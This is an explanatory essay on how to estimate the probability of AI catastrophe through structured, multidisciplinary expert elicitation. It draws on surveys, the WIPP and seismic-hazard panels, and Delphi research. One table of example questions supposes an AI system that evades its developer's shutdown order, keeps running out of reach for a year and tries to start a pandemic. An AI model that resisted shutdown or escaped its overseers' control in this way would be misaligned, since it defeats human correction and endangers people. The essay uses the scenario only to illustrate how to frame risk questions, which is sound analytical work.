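# Structured multidisciplinary expert elicitation for the probability of AI catastrophe

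## What surveys of AI researchers leave out, and what structured elicitation adds

Structured expert elicitation collects experts' probabilities by a fixed, documented procedure. The organisers decide beforehand who will take part, which exact questions they will answer, what feedback they will see and how an analyst will combine the results. Safety engineers and scientists use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) lists panels on nuclear safety, volcanoes, dams and water pollution, among other subjects. Some researchers now want to use the method for a quantity that is much harder to estimate, the probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a catastrophe close to it.

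Most published figures for the probability of AI catastrophe come from surveys in which the organisers send one questionnaire to one discipline, usually machine learning, and report the median answer. But machine learning covers only part of the question. For AI to end humanity, somebody has to build a system that could do it, and its makers have to lose control of it or hand it to someone who wants to use it for harm. Those steps are mostly engineering. There also has to be a way to kill people on a vast scale, and whether an engineered virus could do that is a question for virologists. Governments have to fail to notice or fail to act. And the harm has to reach everyone, including people on remote islands with their own food supply, which is a question about epidemics, farming and how small a population can recover. Machine-learning researchers know a great deal about the first steps, but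 only about as much as any other educated person about the last ones.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The usual reference point is a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran with colleagues in October 2023 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research and wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They paid respondents $50 and kept the invitation vague so that worry about AI would not affect who replied. The survey had 2,778 participants, a response rate of 15%.

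Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". All respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers).

| What respondents judged | Answers | Median | Mean |
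|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence, if it exists, has an "extremely bad" effect (human extinction was the example) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Oddly, the median probability for loss of control is twice the median for AI advances as a whole. Losing control of AI is only one of several ways in which AI advances might end humanity, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Chance is a poor explanation, because the 3.2-point gap between the two means is about 2.7 standard errors, going by the published standard deviations, and the 2022 round showed the same pattern. Presumably naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture.

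The median and mean also differ, so one person may quote the median of 5% and another the mean of 16% from the same 1,321 answers. A small group of very worried respondents raises the mean without changing the median, and neither is obviously the right summary.

Wording changed other answers much more. Respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. The low answers came from people who had first read examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's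 methods, Grace replies that a respondent whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, hardly to 5%, and that she knows of only one observation of the effect. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that respondents who say 5% really mean almost zero, but it doesn't settle which format gives more accurate estimates.

The response rate seems the wrong thing to criticize, though critics have often focused on it because they suspect that frightened researchers were more likely to reply. Grace reports that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

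The more serious weakness is that the respondents are experts in AI research and may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors, as the organisers acknowledge in the journal version of their paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Technical knowledge is uneven too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Other groups also give very different estimates. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience whose median fell between 40% and 60% on an adapted version of the 2023 question. That audience was self-selected, and AI had advanced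 considerably between the two surveys, so its estimate should not be treated as a correction of the researchers'. But when estimates depend this heavily on who is asked, a survey needs to justify its choice of respondents.

The 2023 answers are now dated. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the same question to 241 language models and still used the 2023 figures as its benchmark for researchers' views. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Either researchers see little connection between the date and the danger, or they write 5% to mean "unlikely" rather than to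 give a precise estimate.

### What a probability means here, and how to test one

The 5% is a subjective probability, because there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction from which to calculate a frequency. A subjective probability is a degree of belief, which its holder should revise as evidence comes in. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, note that the study of existential risk mostly uses this notion of probability, while fields such as public health rely more on frequencies. People can hold different degrees of belief without anyone having made an arithmetic mistake, but some of those beliefs can still be better than others.

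Suppose a couple want to know whether their new kitchen will be ready for a party on 1 June. The plumber says the pipes will take about a week. Pressed for percentiles, the plumber gives 4, 7 and 15 days. That means a 5% chance of finishing within 4 days, an even chance of finishing within 7, and a 5% chance of needing more than 15. Now the couple dig out the records of forty other jobs and ask for the same three numbers on each, without revealing how long the job took. About four of the forty true durations should fall outside the plumber's outer percentiles. If twenty do, the plumber is badly overconfident. Calibration is this match between the probabilities people state and how often things turn out that way. The forty old jobs are calibration questions, whose answers the questioner knows or soon will, and the new kitchen is the target question. (A plumber who gives huge ranges for every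 job may be well calibrated and still not much help, so it also matters how narrow the ranges are.)

Surveying AI researchers is like the couple asking forty plumbers for the chance that the whole kitchen will be ready by 1 June and taking the median, when most of the plumbers would be thinking mainly about the pipes.

To run a structured elicitation, the couple would ask plumbers how likely the pipes are to be finished on time, electricians how likely the wiring is, assuming the pipes are in, and suppliers how likely the worktop is, assuming both are done. Each step is a link, judged on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. If the answers are 80%, 90% and 70%, the chance that everything is on time is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%. If five electricians disagree about the wiring, the couple need a rule for pooling their estimates, such as taking the average, and should pick it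 before they see the numbers. They might also let the electricians read each other's reasons and revise their estimates.

The distinction between surveys and structured elicitation is not entirely sharp. Grace and colleagues published their questions, tried them out in interviews and preregistered their analysis, which is more procedure than many surveys have. But they did not test the respondents, let them respond to each other's reasons, or give different parts of the question to experts in different fields.

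### How Beard, Rowe and Fox graded the methods

Beard and colleagues, who work on existential risk, examined how people had arrived at 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. Of the sources behind the claims, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI.

They graded ten methods from Very Low to High on four criteria. Rigour is about making good use of scarce evidence: whether a method can draw on many kinds of expertise, turn it into a judgment by suitable means and take in new information later. Under uncertainty they considered whether people can state how unsure they are, and whether the method hides or compounds their doubts. Accessibility is a practical matter, since the research groups in this field are small. Utility covers credibility and use in policy. For the methods that collect opinions, the grades came out like this:

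| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation (more say for better judges) | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation (Delphi panels and relatives) | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets (traders bet on the outcome) | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

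They object that survey organisers often hand out questionnaires at conferences, where people influence each other, and that few show much concern for the diversity of their participants or for measuring uncertainty. They name the earlier work of Grace and colleagues as the exception. They also point out that medians do not combine properly, however carefully a survey is run. Suppose one respondent gives a 90% chance that superintelligence arrives and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone, another gives 10% and 90%, and a third gives 50% for both. Their personal probabilities of extinction are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median is 9%. But multiplying the median answers to the two questions gives 50% × 50%, or 25%, which is nearly three times as high.

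Enhanced solicitation received better grades because it can draw on several disciplines, requires experts to justify their numbers and lets them revise. In a Delphi panel, experts answer the same questions over two or more rounds, and between rounds they read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons. Beard and colleagues describe a case in which a survey would have recorded only probabilities of zero. David Manheim, a risk researcher, asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural epidemic that kills a billion people, and they rejected the idea. Manheim reminded them that other natural events could have catastrophic effects, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. After that, only one still called it impossible, and that expert now argued that public health measures would always suffice.

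Persistent questioning could also push people towards the answer the interviewer has in mind. Beard and colleagues list other dangers. The organisers' choice of experts can determine the result, panellists may adjust their answers to fit in, and discussion may polarise them.

The poor mark for weighted aggregation is more surprising, since Beard and colleagues accept that weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions has beaten simple averaging in several studies. Their objection is specific to extinction. Analysts can test an expert on near-term AI milestones, but they have no obvious way to find out how success on those relates to success on the long-term question. Anyone designing an elicitation that relies on testing experts has to address this problem.

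The grades are informal judgments by a few specialists, who admit to extra doubt about several of them, including three of the four for enhanced solicitation. No method has a track record on human extinction that anyone could grade, so the table is most useful for the reasons behind its grades. The specialists still single out AI as a prime candidate for structured work because unstructured surveys were so common there. They also remarked that nobody had used a Delphi panel to put numbers on existential risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has begun to fill that gap with a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, although its threshold for catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths, is far below extinction.

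### Baum's reply

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute answered the evaluation in 2020. Baum's main addition is a small piece of algebra:

$$P_{EC} = P_1 \times P_2, \qquad P_2 = P(S \geq S_T)$$

Here $P_{EC}$ is the probability that some event causes an existential catastrophe, which Baum defines as the collapse of civilisation or worse. $P_1$ is the probability that the event happens, and $P_2$ is the probability that its severity $S$ reaches the threshold $S_T$ if it does. For a nuclear war, $P_1$ depends on leaders and warning systems, and $P_2$ depends on how well the survivors cope.

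The split matters a great deal for AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes an enormous disaster. The risk of extinction is 5% if half of such disasters would kill everyone, but 0.2% if only one in fifty would. Anyone who answers "5%" has estimated $P_2$, knowingly or not, and a career in machine learning doesn't prepare a person to do that. The threshold is also confusing. Grace admits in the FAQ that it is unclear how much of respondents' probability refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment that people would survive.

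Baum also re-examined the ten methods and found that those that are easier to use tend to give worse results. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reply in *Existential Risk Assessment*. They accept this trade-off but argue that the field is nowhere near the point where more rigour has to mean less ease of use, and could easily improve both at once. That seems right for surveys, where adding a few calibration questions would take little work.

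Baum's last point is that decisions only sometimes need a probability, so analysts should start from the decision. Rowe and Beard (2018), two of the people Baum was answering, separate three uses of such numbers in their earlier working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. Weighing the costs and benefits of a policy requires an accurate probability. Ranking dangers requires only their order, and getting different groups to work together may need only an upper or lower bound that all of them accept. They also warn that an overconfident number can do more harm than no number. The 2023 median is good enough to refute the claim that no AI researcher is worried, which is one of the uses Grace defends, but it is a weak basis for a cost-benefit calculation.

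### What would make an estimate more defensible

Nobody will be able to check an extinction probability against the outcome, so "more defensible" has to refer to how people produced the number. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed a method of structured expert judgment at Delft University of Technology, offers a standard of this kind. Cooke and Goossens distinguish a census, which records the spread of opinion in a community, from rational consensus, in which a group agrees on a method before anyone knows its result. Anyone who later rejects the result has to show that the method broke a rule. The first four tests below are Cooke's conditions for such a method. The last two come from the problems with surveys above.

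1. Scrutability: outsiders can inspect all the data and tools, including the experts' names and answers, and reproduce the result.
2. Empirical control: the analysts check the experts' numbers against facts.
3. Neutrality: the way of combining answers encourages experts to say what they really think, and does not bias the result.
4. Fairness: nobody prejudges an expert before processing the answers.
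5. Match: each question goes to people who know about it.
6. Stability: the answer survives reasonable changes in design, such as another wording for the same event, another panel chosen by the same rule, or another sensible way of pooling.

Matching experts to questions conflicts slightly with fairness, because somebody has to decide in advance which field should answer which question. Organisers of Cooke's panels face the same choice whenever they recruit. The sensible reading of fairness is that organisers may choose the discipline beforehand but may not favour particular people within it.

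Empirical control is the hardest requirement to meet. Cooke and Goossens hold that a problem suits expert judgment only if relevant theories and measurements exist but the quantity itself cannot be measured in practice. This rules out the speed of light, which physicists have measured, and the inclinations of a god, on which there are no experts. The toxicity of a substance to humans qualifies, since toxicologists have data from other species. Extinction from AI, taken as a whole, is uncomfortably close to the god example, though some of the steps that could lead to it, such as the spread of an engineered virus, look more like the toxicity example. Cooke and Goossens say that analysts who can find no relevant calibration questions should give up on rational consensus and settle for one of the other goals, such as a census.

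Grace and colleagues carried out a census, and by that standard they did it well. Their survey has a mixed record on the six tests. Its questions and methods are public, but readers cannot tell who gave which answer. There is a case for that secrecy, since Manheim's disease specialists refused to be quoted for fear of harming their reputations. The survey does well on neutrality and fairness, because it counts every respondent equally and a median gives them little reason to exaggerate. It fails on empirical control, because it would give a respondent who had misjudged every past AI milestone as much weight as one who had foreseen them all. It also fails on match for everything beyond the engineering. Its results are stable under some changes but not others. The medians stayed between 5% and 10% under four wordings, but switching from median to mean tripled the answer to the most general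 extinction question.

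## Dividing one question among panels from several disciplines

Assigning each link to the discipline that knows about it would fix the mismatch in surveys of AI researchers, but someone has to define the links and choose the panels. Nuclear safety analysts have worked in a similar way since the 1980s, and two of their projects left detailed records of what went well and what didn't.

### Writing the questions

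The organisers first write out a route to the outcome, one link at a time. Here is a possible chain for one route to human extinction, in which an AI system escapes its developer's control and spreads an engineered disease:

| Question | Discipline |
|---|---|
| Before 2050, will an AI system keep running for a year on computers its developer cannot reach, after the developer has ordered a shutdown? | Computer security |
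| If so, will such a system try, within ten years, to start a pandemic that kills at least a billion people? | AI alignment, for want of anything closer |
| If it tries, will a pathogen made at its direction kill at least a billion people within two years? | Epidemiology |
| If a billion people die this way, will every human being be dead fifty years later? | Demography |

The questions include dates and thresholds so that an all-knowing observer could answer yes or no without asking what the organisers meant. Decision analysts call this the clairvoyant test. "Will AI get out of control?" fails it because the question doesn't specify how far out of control, or for how long. The questions about shutdown, deaths and survivors more or less pass, but the question about an attempt does not quite pass because someone still has to decide what counts as an attempt by a machine.

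No discipline obviously covers that question either. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, come closest, but they have not been able to study a system that has been at large for a year. Historians and criminologists know about people who try to kill on a vast scale, but that knowledge may not apply to software at all. Organisers could ask a mixed panel to estimate this link and accept a wide range of answers. Or they could publish the rest of the chain without it, as the chance of extinction if such an attempt happens, and let readers supply their own number. That would look less impressive than a complete estimate, but it would show readers exactly where expertise is lacking.

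The wording of a condition also determines who is competent to answer. Epidemiologists can say a good deal about a disease that spreads like measles, kills half the people it infects and appears in ten cities in the same week. If the organisers ask instead about a disease designed by an AI that is far better at biology than any human, the answer depends mostly on what the AI can do, and an epidemiologist knows no more about that than anyone else. With the first wording, however, somebody still has to estimate how likely such a disease is to arise, so the chain of questions needs another step and probably another panel.

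Once the questions are written, the organisers need a timetable. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory in New Mexico, planned its 1990 expert panels in ten steps. Staff choose the issues, choose the experts, write a statement of each issue, train the experts in giving probabilities and present the issues to them. The experts then prepare analyses on their own, meet to discuss them, and give their probabilities to a trained interviewer. Finally, analysts combine the answers and send the result to the experts for review. If each link has its own panel, the panels also need to share their assumptions. Otherwise the epidemiologists may assume a clumsy chatbot while the security researchers assume a system that could run a laboratory.

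### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

Sandia used this procedure on a question at least as strange as extinction from AI. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a repository for radioactive waste from US weapons production, 655 metres down in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The regulations called for probabilities of a radioactive release over 10,000 years. Earlier calculations showed that the waste would stay put for 50,000 years if nobody disturbed it, so the main danger was that somebody would dig or drill into it by accident after everyone had forgotten what was there. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how Sandia put the problem to sixteen experts. One of them, the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford, recalls in *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (2000) that he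 told the caller from Sandia the task was impossible, and that the caller agreed.

Sandia asked 71 people at scientific societies, government agencies, public interest groups and elsewhere to nominate experts, and received 126 nominations. Seventy nominees sent letters of interest. A committee of three professors, from oceanography, geology and decision analysis, rated them on criteria that included evidence of expertise, impartiality and having no stake in the findings. The committee selected the sixteen people whom at least two of its members had placed above their own cutoffs. It then divided them into four teams, grouping people based near each other while keeping a mix of disciplines on each team.

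In August 1990 the experts spent three days on briefings, training in probability and a tour of the site. Over the next two months each was to spend about two weeks on a written analysis. In October every team presented its work to the other teams and to a separate panel that would later design warning markers for the site. Sandia had asked the experts not to settle their probabilities before this exchange. After the presentations, decision analysts interviewed the teams and taped the sessions.

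Every team received the whole question and could divide it up as it liked. Hora and colleagues preferred mixed teams because the future of society belongs to no single discipline, and because people on one team talk to each other anyway. When specialists work on separate parts of a problem, they note, somebody has to organise that communication. The four teams came up with four quite different structures:

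| Team | Disciplines | How the team divided the future | Chance of at least one intrusion by drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Sociology, law, futures research, physics | Backwards, from harmful events to the societies that might cause them | 3.7% |
| Southwest | Physics, operations research, engineering and social science, geography | By who controls the site, then by the path of technology | 6.9% |
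| Washington A | Resource economics, political science, environmental law, physics | By how hungry society is for resources | 20.2% |
| Washington B | Climatology, risk analysis, law, history | By combinations of wealth, government control, climate and prices | 1.0% |

The Southwest team thought it almost certain (99.9%) that the United States would lose political control of the site at some point in 10,000 years. If that happened, its members gave on average a 44% chance to a "seesaw" future, in which technology collapses and then recovers, and a 14% chance of an intrusion in that future. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 6%. The seesaw future is dangerous because people forget the site and later regain the ability to drill. The other futures add about 2%, for a total of 8%, although individual members' totals ranged from 3% to 22%.

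Washington A was much gloomier. For three of its members, the analysts calculated a 23% chance of intrusion in the first 200 years and a further 17% after that. (The executive summary gives a range of 0.0095 to 0.07 for these two teams. This seems to come from single branches of their trees, so anyone who quotes it will badly understate what the teams thought.)

The fourth member of Washington A gave an overall probability of 7%, but this expert's answers to the separate links implied 70%. The tenfold difference came entirely from different assumptions about guards at the site. The overall figure allowed for guards, who the expert thought had a 90% chance of still being effective after 200 years if society carried on much as now, while the answers to the links assumed there were none. A reader who saw only the 70% would have mistaken this relatively optimistic expert for the most pessimistic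 member of the panel.

The last column of the table is probably the most useful result for anyone planning a panel on AI. One committee chose all four teams from the same pool by the same rule, yet their estimates for drilling differ by a factor of twenty. Some of that difference arises because Boston and Washington B counted only oil and gas wells, while the other two included excavation or mining. But a project that had hired only one of these teams could not have seen how much its estimate depended on which team it chose.

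Letting the teams set their own terms also made their answers hard to combine. Two teams estimated the probability of a first intrusion, while the other two mostly gave expected numbers of boreholes, dams and so on. Hora and colleagues declined to combine the answers because the teams had defined intrusion differently. Even someone who knew the future would have had trouble applying some of the definitions. Washington B's estimates depended on whether government control was "prudent and effective", which is partly a matter of opinion. Washington A's four futures could follow one another over the centuries, but the analysts had to treat them as mutually exclusive to do the calculation.

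The record also shows why experts should write down their reasons. After the interviews, the analysts found that they lacked figures from the Boston team on wells for injecting industrial waste, so they asked for them by post. Three members replied with numbers but no explanation, and the numbers imply a 1%, a 29% and an 82% chance of hitting the repository. Nobody can tell whether the three disagreed about the future or read the question differently, and Hora and colleagues say they have less than full confidence in the figures.

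Outsiders can check the calculations that the analysts published. The calculation for drilling between 200 and 500 years ahead appears to use the 20% chance that the Washington B team gave to government control failing in the first 200 years, instead of the 67% it gave for the later period. Using 67% raises the chance of drilling above the site from about 5% to about 16%.

*A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* describes how analysts combined the experts' judgments about future societies, the survival of markers and their power to deter people into a rate of intrusion that changes over time. Neill (1995), in *Non-Conservative Assumptions in the 1992 Performance Assessment*, argued that analysts had elicited the intrusion probabilities improperly and so underestimated the release of radioactive material. Hora and colleagues themselves thought that the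 experts' qualitative findings, such as the list of ways people might intrude, were perhaps more valuable than the probabilities.

### SSHAC and the earthquake studies

The second precedent began in the late 1980s, when Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the US power industry, each estimated how often strong shaking would hit nuclear plants in the eastern half of the country. Large earthquakes are so rare there that geologists do not fully understand what causes them, and both groups relied on expert judgment. According to later guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the results differed significantly, both in the average hazard and in the views of individual experts. This was a problem because engineers need a single figure for the shaking that a reactor must withstand.

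The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which deliberated for four years and published its advice as *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) is a journal article summarising the committee's findings. The members had expected to advise on geology as well as procedure, but after examining earlier seismic hazard studies they concluded that differences between results usually came from the procedure. Experts had met too little face to face. Sponsors had fixed the rule for combining answers in advance and refused to change it. Nobody was clearly responsible for the final result, and the experts had argued for their own theories when they were also meant to be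 judging everyone else's.

SSHAC's main remedy was to separate the roles. A proponent argues for one model. A resource expert explains a data set or a method without arguing for a conclusion. An evaluator listens to all of them, weighs the competing models and gives a probability distribution. An integrator combines the evaluators' judgments and has to defend the result. In the largest studies, a team of two or three people, which SSHAC calls the technical facilitator/integrator, fills this last role and also runs the discussions.

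Budnitz and colleagues want the integrator to get the experts to agree on one distribution that fairly represents the views of the whole informed scientific community. The experts need not agree on the right model, or even on the same probabilities. Each evaluator first gives a personal judgment and then estimates what that community would say. This kind of agreement is easier to reach because people who cannot settle a scientific dispute can often agree on how opinion is divided between the two sides.

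The approach can also deal with extreme answers. One expert in an earlier study was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that opinion a fifth of the total weight. But if the panel, including the outlier, agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would hold that view, the integrator can weight it at one in a hundred instead.

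Not every study needs all this, and SSHAC set out four levels, each more complex and expensive than the last. At Level 1, a small team reviews the literature and makes its own assessment. At Level 2, the team also contacts proponents and resource experts, and at Level 3 it brings them together in workshops. Level 4 adds a separate panel of evaluators under the facilitator/integrator. In 2009, Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues published the lessons from large studies in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (a PSHA is a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis).

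The split between proponents and evaluators would suit the AI debate well. Someone who has argued for ten years that AI will kill everyone, or that the idea is silly, may be an excellent proponent but a poor evaluator. A panel needs to hear from people on both sides, but neither side should set the final probabilities.

SSHAC's goal of representing a community is harder to transfer to AI. Seismologists more or less know who the other seismologists are. On the question of whether an escaped AI would try to kill people, one expert in three or one in fifty might hold the alarming view, depending on whether the community includes only alignment researchers or all of computer science. Even a fair picture of what a community thinks is still a census in Cooke's sense, though a much better informed one, because it doesn't test those views against facts. SSHAC also lets the integrator reduce an expert's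 weight after seeing the answers. This avoids absurd results but conflicts with the principle that a group should agree on its method before anyone knows the outcome. A reasonable compromise would be to publish beforehand the circumstances in which the integrator may depart from equal weights.

### Selection, misunderstood conditions and missing routes

The easiest way to rig an elicitation is to pick the panel. Published selection rules help, because a critic can follow them and see whether a second panel gives a similar answer. WIPP had published rules and an outside committee, but its selection is still open to objection. Ten of the sixteen experts appear on Sandia's list of people it had asked for nominations, and its letter had encouraged them to nominate themselves if qualified. Stephen Hora sat on the selection committee, interviewed teams and was first author of the report. Benford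 recalls that no women accepted Sandia's invitations. None of this suggests cheating, and the volunteers may well have been the best people available. But an AI panel will have far more hostile readers than WIPP did. Its organisers would do better to keep nominators off the panel, have different people do the recruiting and the interviewing, and draw lots among candidates who meet the standard. They should pay for two panels on the most disputed links, since the WIPP teams show how much two sensible panels can differ.

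A specialist may also answer a different question from the one asked. An epidemiologist who thinks rogue AI is nonsense could easily imagine the weakest version of it when asked to assume it, much as Manheim's disease specialists at first dismissed the epidemic they were asked about. The usual remedy is to hold workshops across panels. SSHAC adds a useful exercise from teaching, in which people must be able to explain an argument back to the person who made it, whether or not they agree, before they count as having understood it. Before giving any numbers, the epidemiologists could describe the escaped AI to the security researchers until the security researchers recognised it. The interviewer could then ask for each estimate with and without the assumption most likely to cause trouble, which would have exposed the problem with the guards at once.

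Panels may still hold incompatible assumptions after a workshop. Two of the four WIPP teams recommended that Sandia at least consider leaving the site unmarked, because a monument might attract curious people. The markers panel had been due to hear the teams' presentations, but the first principle in Sandia National Laboratories' *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* is that the site must be marked. Such a disagreement is acceptable as long as the analysts notice it before they multiply one panel's answers by another's.

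The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a chain covers only the routes somebody thought of. Mixed teams are good at extending the list. The regulations treated exploratory drilling as the worst case anyone had to consider, but the WIPP teams came up with robot miners tunnelling in from the side, a transport tunnel from Texas to California, and dams that let water seep into the salt. That is a good reason to have a mixed group look for routes before the definitions are fixed and the links are assigned to specialists. But the teams also ruled things out. Benford says the Southwest team set aside war, sabotage, terrorism and large asteroid impacts, among other things, at the start, and he wonders what unconscious blinders its members also had.

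Organisers can also ask for the probability that the outcome happens in some way that is not on the list, but someone has to keep that probability in the analysis through to the final figure. Sandia's instructions set up a similar class for futures of which people can conceive little or nothing, and assigned it whatever probability the describable futures left over. In the Southwest and Washington A trees that the analysts drew, however, the named futures added up to 100%, so the inconceivable ones had a probability of zero.

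For AI, the probability left over for unlisted routes could be large. No single discipline covers those routes, so every panel would have to estimate that probability and give reasons, and their answers would be much like the ones people already give in surveys. If the experts put 1% on the listed chains and 5% on everything else, most of the total is still a guess about the whole question, and the organisers should publish the two numbers separately.

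## Delphi panels and their revised forms

Experts on a panel will give different answers even when the questions are carefully written. In a Delphi panel, they read each other's arguments without knowing who made them. This is a compromise between meeting to argue, where they may defer to whoever is most senior or sounds most certain, and having an analyst average their first guesses, where they learn nothing from each other.

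### How a Delphi panel works

Norman Dalkey, one of the method's inventors, describes its three basic features in a report from the 1960s (Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*). The answers are anonymous, the organisers control the feedback, and the group's final answer is a statistic. In practice, a panel goes like this:

1. A facilitator sends everyone the same questions. Each panellist answers alone and gives reasons.
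2. The facilitator sends back a summary without names. It usually contains the median, the interquartile range (which covers the middle half of the answers) and the reasons.
3. The panellists answer again. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) describes in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, which uses four questionnaires, the facilitator invites anyone outside the interquartile range to defend the answer or reconsider it.
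4. The facilitator repeats the feedback and revision until a stopping rule applies, and then reports the final median and spread.

Some facilitators stop a Delphi panel when enough panellists agree. This is a bad rule for estimating a probability, because it means repeating the question until the panel agrees. It is safer to fix the number of rounds in advance or to stop when the answers no longer change. The panel may still be split into two camps at the end, which is useful to know.

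Asking only the outliers to defend their estimates also gives them an incentive to conform. Suppose six panellists write 5% out of habit and a seventh writes 40% after months of research. Only the seventh has to do extra work, and the easiest way to avoid it in the next round is to write 5% like everyone else. Organisers can reduce this incentive by asking every panellist for reasons.

The facilitator has a lot of power. The experts never meet face to face, so the facilitator has to pass on important information, according to *The Delphi method*, part of OTexts' forecasting textbook. If the facilitator leaves a good argument out of a summary, the other experts won't see it.

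### The RAND experiment

Dalkey and Olaf Helmer (also known as Helmer-Hirschberg) developed Delphi at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. RAND researchers had already tried combining the forecasts of horse-racing experts, which anyone could check within a day. Nobody could check the answer to the question that Dalkey and Helmer chose. They asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. (The imaginary Soviet planner's aim was to cut American arms production by a set amount.)

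The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. After further rounds, the range narrowed to 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The original report stayed secret for about ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published a shortened version, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They wrote that they had devised the method to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

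The panel's highest answer was at first a hundred times its lowest, but by the end it was only about twice as high. This narrowing shows that the experts came to agree, but not that their answers became more accurate. If the right number was 1,000, for example, it was inside the panel's first range but outside its last.

### Does it improve accuracy?

Researchers can answer this by giving panels questions that have known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed such experiments in the most cited assessment of the method (Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*). They compared Delphi with the plain average of people who never interacted, and with ordinary group discussion:

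| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple average of separate answers | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| An ordinary discussion group | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi were no better than averaging, it would win by 12 to 2 or more by chance less than 1% of the time. A result of 5 to 1 or better would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so the evidence that Delphi beats ordinary meetings is much weaker. Both calculations treat the studies as independent and ignore unpublished ones. A count of wins also doesn't show how large the improvement was. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, which suggests that the benefit may come from having some sensible structure rather than from Delphi in particular.

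*Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* points out that there are few validation studies of the technique and that these often omit details of how the panels worked. Many of the experiments asked students factual questions, which is very different from asking experts to judge an unprecedented event.

In 2011, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong reported a later, less encouraging experiment in which 227 people estimated ten percentages in face-to-face meetings, Delphi panels or one of two other formats. The methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, although Delphi did better than a plain average of separate estimates. Delphi's advantage over averaging therefore has some support, but any advantage over a normal meeting may be small or depend on the task.

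Sackman, of RAND, wrote the harshest critique, *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and argued for replacing it with properly designed questionnaires. Sackman also complained that organisers defined "expert" loosely and that the feedback nudged panellists towards the group's view. There was also considerable evidence that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable results. The later experiments weaken the claim that Delphi is useless, but the complaint about feedback still stands.

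### Why agreement is not evidence of truth

Dalkey found that answers usually drew closer together from round to round, mostly between the first and second. Accuracy also tended to improve on questions where the experimenters could check it. But answers can converge even if nobody learns anything, so convergence alone does not show that a panel has moved closer to the truth.

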